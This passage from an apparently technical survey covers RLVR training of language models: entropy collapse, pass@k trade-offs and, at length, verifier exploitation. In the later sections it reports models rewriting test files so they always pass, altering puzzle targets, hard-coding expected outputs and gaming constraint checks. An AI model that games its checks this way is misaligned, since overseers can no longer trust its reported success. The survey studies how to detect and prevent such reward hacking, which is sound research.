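In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tracked the average entropy of its token choices. The entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and then stayed close to zero. The curve looked much the same whether they made eight updates per batch of rollouts or one.

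Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on how likely the token already was. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives a rough rule for this. Rewarding a token of probability $p$ lowers entropy if $-\ln p$ is below the current entropy and raises it otherwise, and penalising the token does the opposite. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. The likely token has $-\ln 0.9=0.11$, so rewarding it lowers entropy. The unlikely token has $-\ln 0.1=2.30$, so rewarding it raises entropy.

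Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewarding correct rollouts mostly lowers entropy, while penalising wrong rollouts mostly raises it. These effects could cancel, but Xu and colleagues added up the estimated effect of every token and found a strongly negative total effect on entropy during the first 50 steps, when entropy was collapsing.

Once entropy is near zero, the policy can learn little from further training. If it gives nearly the same answer to a prompt eight times, that group of answers usually produces no update, so the policy keeps failing the prompts it already fails. Chen, Shi and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy.

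*ReToolSQL* (2026) shows such a stall in a model trained to write database queries. Without a KL penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 steps and accuracy levelled off. A small penalty during the first 80 steps slowed the fall, and accuracy kept improving well past that point. But KL penalties don't always preserve variety. One raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 72.0 in the setup of Plyusov and colleagues, while Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that a penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

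A model that has learned a task should be more certain of its answers, so a fall in entropy isn't a fault in itself. Chen, Shi and colleagues cite a fitted relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$, $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, in which performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes the training of research agents, therefore counts a sustained fall as collapse only if reward has also stopped rising. Training then goes back to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The rule also needs to exclude cases where the policy has solved nearly all its training prompts, because reward stops rising then too.

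### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

In a hypothetical test with two problems, training raises the success rate on problem A from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers it on problem B from 0.02 to 0.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.508 | 0.997 |
| After | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Losing the 2% success rate on problem B lowers average pass@1 by only 0.01, but 256 attempts at that rate would have solved the problem 99.4% of the time. The gain on problem A raises pass@1 a lot but doesn't improve pass@256. The pass@k curves from before and after training cross between three and four attempts.

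A fall in pass@k doesn't have to mean that the model lost alternative methods, because Problem B may never have had more than one solution. Plyusov and colleagues tested this with mazes in which only one route counts as correct, and pass@k still dropped during training. By the end, depending on the group size, GRPO's pass@1 was 65.6% to 75.8% and its pass@256 was 67.3% to 76.9%, so 255 extra attempts per maze solved hardly any more mazes.

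Yue and colleagues gave the first large-scale evidence of such a crossover. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

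They checked two simple explanations for the gap. The first was that the base model might have been making lucky guesses, so they read its accepted answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, those with success rates under 5%. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The second was that the trained model might have needed only a higher sampling temperature. Raising the temperature until its entropy matched the base model's narrowed the gap only slightly.

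Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, used far larger budgets, up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 16,384 on some puzzles. They sorted the results by which model found a correct answer:

| Trained model | Both | Only the starting model | Only the trained model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
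| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |

They describe these as counts of solutions, but the mathematics counts add up to 1,547, the number of problems in their six mathematics tests. The table therefore shows which problems each model could solve, not how many ways it could solve them. Losses outnumber gains in every row, but they are small. Even ProRL could still solve 93% of the problems that its starting model could solve. The most quoted result, a fall from 93.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 with 8,192 attempts, is a difference of three problems.

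*What Broke &amp; Why*, a recent paper, reports that RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores equal 20 and 19 out of 30, so if the test had 30 problems, the drop amounts to one problem.

### The overtraining explanation

Yue and colleagues took the crossover as evidence that RLVR doesn't give a model abilities its base model lacks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues reply that standard RLVR would lower pass@256 even if the model were learning to solve new problems, because most of its updates go to problems that no longer matter for pass@256.

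In their 20-pass run on MATH, described earlier, training past the fifth pass hardly changed pass@1 on new problems but lowered pass@256 on two harder benchmarks by 4.6 points. Over the whole run, the share of training prompts that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Much of the later training therefore used problems that the model could already solve almost every time.

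For pass@256, they argue, the waste starts much earlier. If a problem's success rate is $p$, raising $p$ slightly improves pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k=256$, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate $p$ is 256 at $p=0$ and about $4\times10^{-13}$ at $p=1/8$. One correct rollout in eight suggests a success rate of about 1/8, at which pass@256 is already 1 to fourteen decimal places. Further updates on that problem can barely improve its pass@256, but they still concentrate the policy. By this measure, only problems with no correct rollouts are worth training on.

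The argument is weak where it infers a success rate of 1/8 from one success in eight attempts. A problem with a true rate of 0.1% has a pass@256 of only 23%, and about one in 125 groups will contain a correct rollout. Reinforcing that rollout may be the most useful update in the run, yet under this argument it counts as overtraining. Chen, Zheng and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by treating all success rates as equally likely beforehand, which still assigns 97% of the value to groups with no successes. On a hard training set, very low success rates are more common than that assumption implies. The inference can also be wrong in the other direction. A problem with a 5% success rate yields no correct rollouts in 66% of groups, even though 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it.

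They also tested the argument by training on only one kind of group at a time. Ordinary GRPO would skip groups with no successes, so the researchers gave every wrong rollout a reward of −1. Training only on groups with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on groups with more successes tended to lower it, and higher success rates tended to lower it further. This is good evidence that updates on solved problems cause the decline. The rise is weaker evidence of new ability, because a group with no successes contains no correct answer to reinforce. Training on such a group makes the wrong answers that the model tried less likely and spreads their probability over other answers, which can raise pass@256 just by making the attempts more varied.

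To test directly whether training gave the model new abilities, the researchers had it attempt 976 problems from three held-out benchmarks, 256 times each before an ordinary training run and 256 times each after.

| Change over 20 passes | Problems | At least 2 correct answers in the successful set | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved before, solved after | 38 of 265 | 17 | 3 |
| Solved before, unsolved after | 152 of 711 | 91 | 32 |

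Some of these changes are noise. If a problem's success rate hadn't changed and the two sets of attempts produced five correct answers between them, there would be a 3% chance that all five came from the later set. Noise produces as many gains as losses on average, so it can't explain the 32 well-supported losses when there are only 3 well-supported gains. Those 3 gains could be noise, so the run is only weak evidence that the model learned to solve new problems.

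Chen, Zheng and colleagues are still right that a falling average can hide gains, and their account suggests a simple remedy. With a training method that already gave less weight to correct rollouts, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. The base model's pass@256 was 80.9%. A method that ignores groups with many successes kept pass@256 at or above the base model's on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 was about 2 points lower than GRPO's on two of them. These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, one training set and one run per method.

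### Can RLVR extend what a model can do?

Short training on easy problems mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) and right afterward, judged by its most likely answer. When sampled 64 times per problem, the model before RLVR solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5%.

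*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest counterexample. On the Manufactoria-HAS puzzle family, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did not fully solve any of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. After RLVR in stages on 742 training problems, it solved all 100. Because all 12,800 original attempts failed, the original success rate was probably below 0.03%, so ordinary sampling was very unlikely to produce the solutions.

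*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a mixture of the two patterns in a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* presents the early rise as an expansion of the model's abilities, but also describes the new reasoning patterns as dormant since pretraining, which is close to the sceptics' view. Better formatting could also explain part of the early rise.

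Some of the disagreement is about what it means for the base model to be able to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so this depends on how many attempts it gets. At a success rate of 0.01% per attempt, the model has a 2.5% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts and a 56% chance within 8,192. If the rate rises to 50% after training, a researcher who samples thousands of answers will say that training sharpened an existing ability, while a user who tries only a few times will say that the model learned something new.

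In practice, RLVR is limited by whether any rollout succeeds, because a correct answer that never appears can't earn a reward. Methods that supply a first success should therefore extend a model's ability more reliably. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guides the model on a small number of problems it always fails, until some rollouts succeed and ordinary training can take over. This improved pass@256 more consistently than plain RLVR did. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

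### Comparing measures of variety

Papers on lost variety measure different things, and the results can point in opposite directions.

| Measure | What it captures | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | uncertainty about the next word | longer answers, variation in wording |
| Answer entropy | spread of final answers | accuracy |
| Pass@k | share of problems solved in k attempts | lucky guesses, formatting |
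| Clusters of similar solutions | number of distinct methods | the judge's idea of "similar" |

Token entropy is the easiest measure to track, but it can be badly misleading. In the tests by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, ProRL's token entropy was higher than its starting model's (0.52 compared with 0.44), while the entropy of its final answers was only about half as high (0.66 compared with 1.30). *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which a model trained on its own sampled demonstrations had higher token entropy but lower pass@16 than one trained with reinforcement learning.

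Answer entropy has a different flaw. Most mathematics problems have only one correct answer, so the measure mainly reflects the variety of wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, which gives an answer entropy of 1.84. If its accuracy rises to 90% and its errors stay just as varied, the entropy falls to 0.56, even if the model can use as many methods as before. The decline that Wu, Xuan and colleagues report in every trained model is therefore partly due to improved accuracy.

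Counting the distinct methods in a model's solutions comes closest to what people mean by variety, but it requires a judge to decide which solutions use the same method. *BODHI* (2026) sampled 128 continuations of each of 200 partly written solutions and had a language model group them by meaning. Models trained with reinforcement learning produced less varied continuations. Plyusov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score the variety of strategies in correct solutions, and models trained with less weight on groups with many successes scored higher. That result supports their account more directly than pass@256 does, because the scores exclude wrong answers.

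More variety doesn't necessarily mean better learning. Rahman and colleagues also had a judge model group similar answers. By that measure, Llama's answers stayed more varied than Qwen's, even though Llama did worse on new problems, as described earlier. A later section covers whether entropy before training predicts how a run will turn out.

### When lost variety is a defect

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for someone who asks a question once and reads one answer. In the two-problem example, that person is better off with the trained model, which is right 45% of the time instead of 26%. The trained model is also better under majority voting, in which the model answers many times and returns the most common answer. A correct answer that appears 2% of the time will rarely be the most common, so losing it makes almost no difference.

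Some of the lost pass@k doesn't matter, because a model can get a short answer right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. Models don't guess at random, and most of the solutions that Yue and colleagues read were sound, but few of those solutions were from AIME. Of six difficult AIME problems that the base model had answered correctly, five had at least one solution with valid reasoning. When pass@k allows thousands of attempts on a test with short answers, evaluators need to check the reasoning too.

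The loss of variety is serious when a tool such as a proof checker or a good test suite can identify correct attempts. A developer can then run the model 256 times and keep whatever passes, so pass@256 measures how well the system actually performs. In the example, the system would go from solving nearly every problem to solving half. Searching for new proofs or programs depends on rare successes, so a developer who chooses a checkpoint for that work by pass@1 may choose the wrong one.

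Variety also protects against a method that stops working. Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change in conditions disables some of the correct answers, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all of them keeps the highest success rate in the worst case. If a policy uses four methods equally often, losing one removes a quarter of its successes, while a policy that relies on a single method can lose all of them. This assumes that the methods fail separately and that the policy can't switch, and nobody has shown how often this protection matters for language models in use.

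Losing variety also hinders further training, because the policy then produces groups of answers with identical rewards. A developer who plans another stage of RLVR may want to give up some pass@1 now to keep rare solutions available. How much to give up depends on the prompt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that easy prompts benefit from concentrating on fewer answers, while prompts at the edge of the model's ability need variety, so one entropy setting for the whole training set suits neither.

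## When does training teach a model to exploit errors in its verifier?

RLVR makes accepted answers more common, including wrong ones. The policy can learn to rely on a mistake if the verifier accepts it every time. If the verifier accepts a mistake once by chance, it will probably reject the same mistake next time, and later updates will cancel the effect.

### Random and persistent errors

Suppose the verifier for the cube problem gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of rollouts. The correct answer, 72, then earns 0.8 on average and the wrong answer, 84, earns 0.2, so over many rollouts training still favours 72. Now suppose the verifier instead lists both 72 and 84 as correct. Both earn 1 every time, so more rollouts won't make training favour 72.

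Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), which has three tests per problem, and evaluated it on 90 others. In the main experiment they inverted all the test results for a whole group of rollouts with probability $p$, and drew again each time the prompt came up. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is

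$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At $p=0.2$ the average push still points the right way, at 60% of its normal strength. At $p=0.5$ it vanishes.

The model scored 0.890 with clean rewards. Its score stayed within 1 point of that when rewards were inverted in up to 20% of groups, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially from 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At the same 10% rate, inverting the rewards of single rollouts also seemed to do more harm than inverting those of whole groups (final scores of 0.863 and 0.883, respectively), probably because inverting a single reward changes which rollouts in a group look best.

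Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. There was only one run per judge, and the smaller judge was also less precise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistent errors. But a judge's mistakes depend on the code it reads, so the policy can learn which code triggers them, which isn't possible when the errors are random inversions.

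### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* adds errors to an exact verifier by fixed rules. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and every training problem was new, so memorizing prompts can't explain the results. The table shows pass@1 on 500 fresh problems after training.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
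| exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A verifier that persistently rejects correct answers mostly just delays learning, because the policy can switch to a form of answer that the verifier accepts. In an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

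Training suffered lasting damage when the verifier persistently accepted wrong answers. When it accepted near misses, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50. The rollouts within each group then had identical rewards, so the updates stopped and accuracy levelled off. For Qwen, training contributed less to the plateau than it seems, because lowering the sampling temperature to 0.6 alone raises the untrained model's accuracy to 53.3%.

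"Certainly" and "python" earn the same reward, but they come with different behaviour. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of ordinary working. Models trained with "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. To predict which will happen, the researchers average the advantage that an exact verifier would give to the answers containing a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

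Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers containing the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage under the exact verifier. A positive $C(t)$ means that the trigger tends to accompany correct answers. They computed this before training for many three-word phrases and then trained one OLMo model on each of 51. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase that the verifier always accepts | Share of answers before training | $C(t)$ | True correctness after training |
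|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Training collapses when the verifier mistakenly rewards a common phrase that accompanies wrong answers. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without answering. If the phrase is rarer, it tends to disappear, because the rewards for correct answers outweigh the rewards for the phrase. A rewarded phrase that accompanies correct answers spreads even if it is fairly rare, and accuracy then levels off.

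The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well the trained models perform. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the verifier accepted fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse than with both sides, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. Using the exact verifier at one step in ten mostly removed the plateaus, but the researchers had to use it at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

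### The argument that training only selects

All of these errors were planted. For errors that a verifier makes naturally, one view is that RLVR only selects mistakes the base model already makes. The argument starts from the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted answer to a prompt gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the ratio between any two accepted answers stays what it was in the reference model.

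Suppose the base model answers the cube problem with 72, which is correct, 20% of the time and with 84, which is wrong, 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts both. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy raises these rates to 57% and 14%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at one in five, so this isn't verifier exploitation as defined here. The verifier gap still grows from 5 to 14 percentage points, because both answers become more common.

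The ratio is constant only within each prompt. If accepted errors are concentrated on hard prompts, the share pooled over all prompts rises anyway, because training increases the number of accepted answers most on those prompts. In the small model behind *Wrong the Same Way*, pure selection would raise the pooled share by 0.057. Researchers who report only the pooled share could mistake this rise for exploitation.

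Real training also may not reach this optimum, and many runs use no KL penalty. As the previous section explained, ordinary updates favour whichever accepted answer is already more common. In the original cube example, where six of eight rollouts ended in 84, training with a verifier that accepted both answers would probably produce a policy that always answers 84.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the selection view on natural errors and preregistered the main analyses. MBPP has about three original tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. MBPP+ adds about a hundred generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or only the added tests as the reward. There were five runs with each reward, and both sets of runs used the same seeds, tasks and settings.

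Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with extra tests, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The weak tests inflated the measured reward without detectably reducing ability.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because training improved both versions by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks. The upper 95% confidence bound on the loss, 0.75 points, is more than a third of that gain. Zhang had registered a loss of up to 1.5 points as acceptable, which is about three quarters of the gain.

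Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found real bugs in 47.6% of them (95% interval 36–61%). Apart from a few unresolved cases, the rest failed because the extra tests were wrong, the inputs were invalid, or the program followed a different convention or ran out of time or memory. Under the first version of the review rules, the share with real bugs was 69%. Repeating the experiment gave 45% for deepseek-coder-1.3b and 63% for Llama-3.2-1B, though Zhang reviewed the Llama programs less thoroughly.

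A small audit before training predicted which tasks would produce accepted errors. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and computed what fraction of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across 216 tasks, this fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were accepted errors during training. On the tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the rest. About half of the accepted errors came from 18 tasks, so a developer could prevent many of them by repairing a small part of the test suite.

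The errors also seemed to come from the untrained models. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang sampled new programs from the untrained models to check 11 recurring errors. For 9 of these errors, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'. In 12–14% of groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was an error, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. The errors still did not become noticeably more common.

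A follow-up with 800 steps found no growth either. It could have detected a rise of about 0.4 points per 100 steps for deepseek-coder, but for Llama it would have missed a four-point rise over the whole run nearly two-thirds of the time. Zhang makes no claims about larger models, longer programs or much longer training.

### Amplification in Countdown-Code

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a very different pattern in *Countdown-Code*. In their task, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It gets one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checks its solution, and it can edit both. It can earn full reward by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number that is easier to reach. The training reward mostly depends on whether the test passes, and the researchers separately check whether the model's expression solves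 the original puzzle.

Only two of eight models learned to exploit the test when trained directly with RLVR. The researchers then added a step before RLVR, fine-tuning models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) passed by tampering. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never tampered. Reinforcement learning then raised the tampering rate to 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and to over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

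Selection can't easily explain a rise this large. If a model solves a puzzle half the time and tampers with it 1% of the time, selection alone would make tampering about 2% of accepted answers. Tampering would reach 100% only on puzzles the model never solves. But Khalifa and colleagues report that some models stopped solving puzzles they could solve before, so tampering displaced real solutions.

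The fine-tuning examples clearly affected whether the model tampered. When the researchers removed the tampered solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tampering stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other countermeasure they tried. The examples also seem to have determined how the model tampered. After fine-tuning on the tampered solutions, it almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, always changed the target.

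Smaller models needed a larger share of tampered examples. When 5%, 10% or 20% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were tampered, a larger share led to earlier exploitation in all three models tested. Qwen2.5-3B's exploitation rate levelled off at about 19% with 5% tampered, and at about 50% with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B's rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar result from another group. When 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering, a model trained only on the test result quickly learned to exploit the test. Adding a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations nearly eliminated the exploitation, and the model solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward.

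The behaviour carried over to other programming problems. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and counted solutions that hard-coded the expected outputs. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hard-coded share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. A small model, GPT-5-nano, judged which solutions were hard-coded, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial. A later section covers broader misbehaviour after exploitation in production training.

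Direct tampering requires write access to the tests, so making them read-only would prevent it. This wouldn't prevent every shortcut, because some verifiers check only part of what the user asked for.

### Instruction following

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies such a verifier. The benchmark IFBench adds a constraint to an ordinary request, and a program checks only the constraint. One request asked for an explanation, and the constraint required the response to contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks. Judge models rated this reply 2 out of 10, and they rated the model's answer to the same request without the constraint 9.33.

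Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with constraint checks as the reward. On average, the share of responses that met the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The training of the released OLMo 3 models included many other tasks, but in all three pairs of checkpoints, the version after RLVR still met more constraints and got lower quality ratings than the version before.

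In these results, quality fell by 1.26 points on prompts that both the base model and the trained model passed. If training only selected among the base model's answers, as the selection view holds, it wouldn't change the mix of passing answers to a given prompt, or their average quality. This argument strictly applies to training prompts, and these were test prompts, so the drop doesn't disprove the selection view, but it is hard to explain without amplification.

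A stronger KL penalty reduced the loss of quality by restricting how much training changed the model. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty large enough to keep quality at its original level cut the gain in constraint satisfaction from 19 points to less than 1. Yoon and colleagues got a better trade-off by adding a small bonus for passing responses whose probability under the original model, given the request alone, was about the same as that of the model's own answers. Averaged over the five configurations, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.59.

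### Errors that many prompts share

Most of the bugs that passed MBPP's tests were specific to one task, while rewriting the test in Countdown-Code works on every puzzle. *Wrong the Same Way* proposes that this difference might explain the conflicting results. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding a wrong answer to one prompt can make that answer more likely on others. Training on those other prompts then reinforces the answer if the verifier accepts it and makes it less likely if the verifier rejects it.

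In a simplified case, the policy gives a certain wrong answer with equal probability on every prompt, all prompts affect each other equally, and the verifier accepts a share $V$ of the rollouts on each. Using the reward minus its average as the advantage, the wrong answer gets $1-V$ where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ where it doesn't. If a share $u$ of prompts accept it, the average push is

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

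At a pass rate of 50%, an error that the verifier accepts on every prompt gets a push of +0.50, and one that it accepts on a single prompt in 64 gets −0.48. An error accepted on three quarters of prompts gets +0.25 at that pass rate, but −0.15 once the pass rate reaches 90%. Training could therefore amplify the same error early on and suppress it later.

One experiment tested this with a two-layer network of 101,706 parameters that multiplies single digits. The task has 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number. The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same wrong number while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed.

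Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong number for each prompt, that share fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong number for all 64 prompts, the share ended at 16.0% and true accuracy at 84.0%.

The rise to 16.0% is weak evidence of amplification on its own, because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%, below the starting value. The difference between shared and separate errors is stronger evidence. In a further test, each prompt had its own copy of the network, so training on one prompt couldn't affect another. The number of prompts sharing an error then made almost no difference.

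Training can increase or reduce exploitation depending on the learning rate, because two effects add together. The first comes from sharing weights across prompts and grows with the number of prompts on which the verifier accepts the error. The second arises within each prompt, even when every prompt has its own parameters, and changes with the size of the updates. At the three lowest learning rates, every run reduced errors that the verifier accepted on only one prompt. At the two highest, every run increased these errors, and accuracy collapsed. At the middle rate, which was three times the rate used for the main results, the exploited share rose by 60 percentage points for an error accepted on all prompts and fell by 10 for errors accepted on only one.

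The formula assumes infinitesimally small updates, so it can't predict the effect of large ones. Large early updates can probably leave the model stuck with a bad mix of answers, because once the verifier accepts nearly all answers, nearly all of them get the same reward. Across training algorithms and learning rates, errors that the verifier accepted more widely led to more exploitation in 10 of 11 settings, and training diverged in the other one.

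Because the network is so small, the researchers could change one thing at a time and calculate the result exactly. This let them show that the mechanism exists and isolate its cause, but not how strong it is in a language model. A shared error in this network is one identical two-digit number, while a language model's shared errors are more often habits, such as editing a test file or leaving out the explanation. The researchers also planted the errors through supervised training, and effects that their formula leaves out were about as large as the one it describes. They present their explanation of the earlier studies as a hypothesis.

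Other results suggest that training doesn't always teach an error that the verifier accepts on every prompt. The verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* accepted "let me verify" on every problem, but the phrase died out. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code never learned to tamper without examples, although tampering would have worked on every puzzle. The policy also has to produce the error often enough to be rewarded for it, and the error has to face little competition from correct answers. Zhang's results don't fully fit either, since errors specific to one task should have become rarer but held steady. Nobody has measured how widely a language model's accepted errors are shared across its training prompts, though Zhang's released rollouts might make this possible.

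If the hypothesis holds for language models, developers should fix widely shared errors first. The researchers trained a small network with both kinds of error and compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the one error that all prompts shared, and 90.9% when they removed the 64 separate errors. Most of this 8-point difference also appeared without shared weights, so weight sharing may explain little of it at this learning rate. At three times the learning rate, the difference was 38 points, and weight sharing accounted for roughly 32 of them. The verifier accepted at least 97% of answers after either repair, so the training reward did not show which repair had worked better.

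## How can verifier exploitation be detected?

A developer who sees only the verifier's verdicts can't reliably tell whether a policy is exploiting the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that this holds even when the developer keeps every prompt, rollout, reward, gradient and set of weights from the run.

### What the training record can't reveal

Suppose the verifier for the cube problem accepts both 72 and 84. In one possible world both answers are correct, and in another only 72 is. If training starts from the same weights and uses the same random numbers in both worlds, the first rollouts are identical, so the verifier gives the same rewards and the trainer makes the same updates. The second batch is then identical too, and so on to the end of the run. Any alarm computed from the record of the run goes off in both worlds or in neither, so it must be wrong in one of them.

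Knowing that the verifier accepts some wrong answers doesn't help much in identifying them, because the record is consistent with any particular accepted answer being either right or wrong. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to work. If it makes wrong answers rarer under one possible labeling of the answers, it makes right answers rarer when those labels are swapped. This applies to KL penalties, which use only the policy and the reference model.

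The proof assumes that the verifier and prompts are fixed and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Dropping the last assumption only increases the number of labellings that fit the verifier's verdicts, so the monitor still can't guarantee detection. However, the result only concerns guarantees that hold across all of these labellings. Anyone who knows some geometry can rule out the labelling in which 84 is correct. Detection is therefore possible, but it always requires knowledge of the task that the verifier doesn't supply.

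### When the share of accepted errors grows

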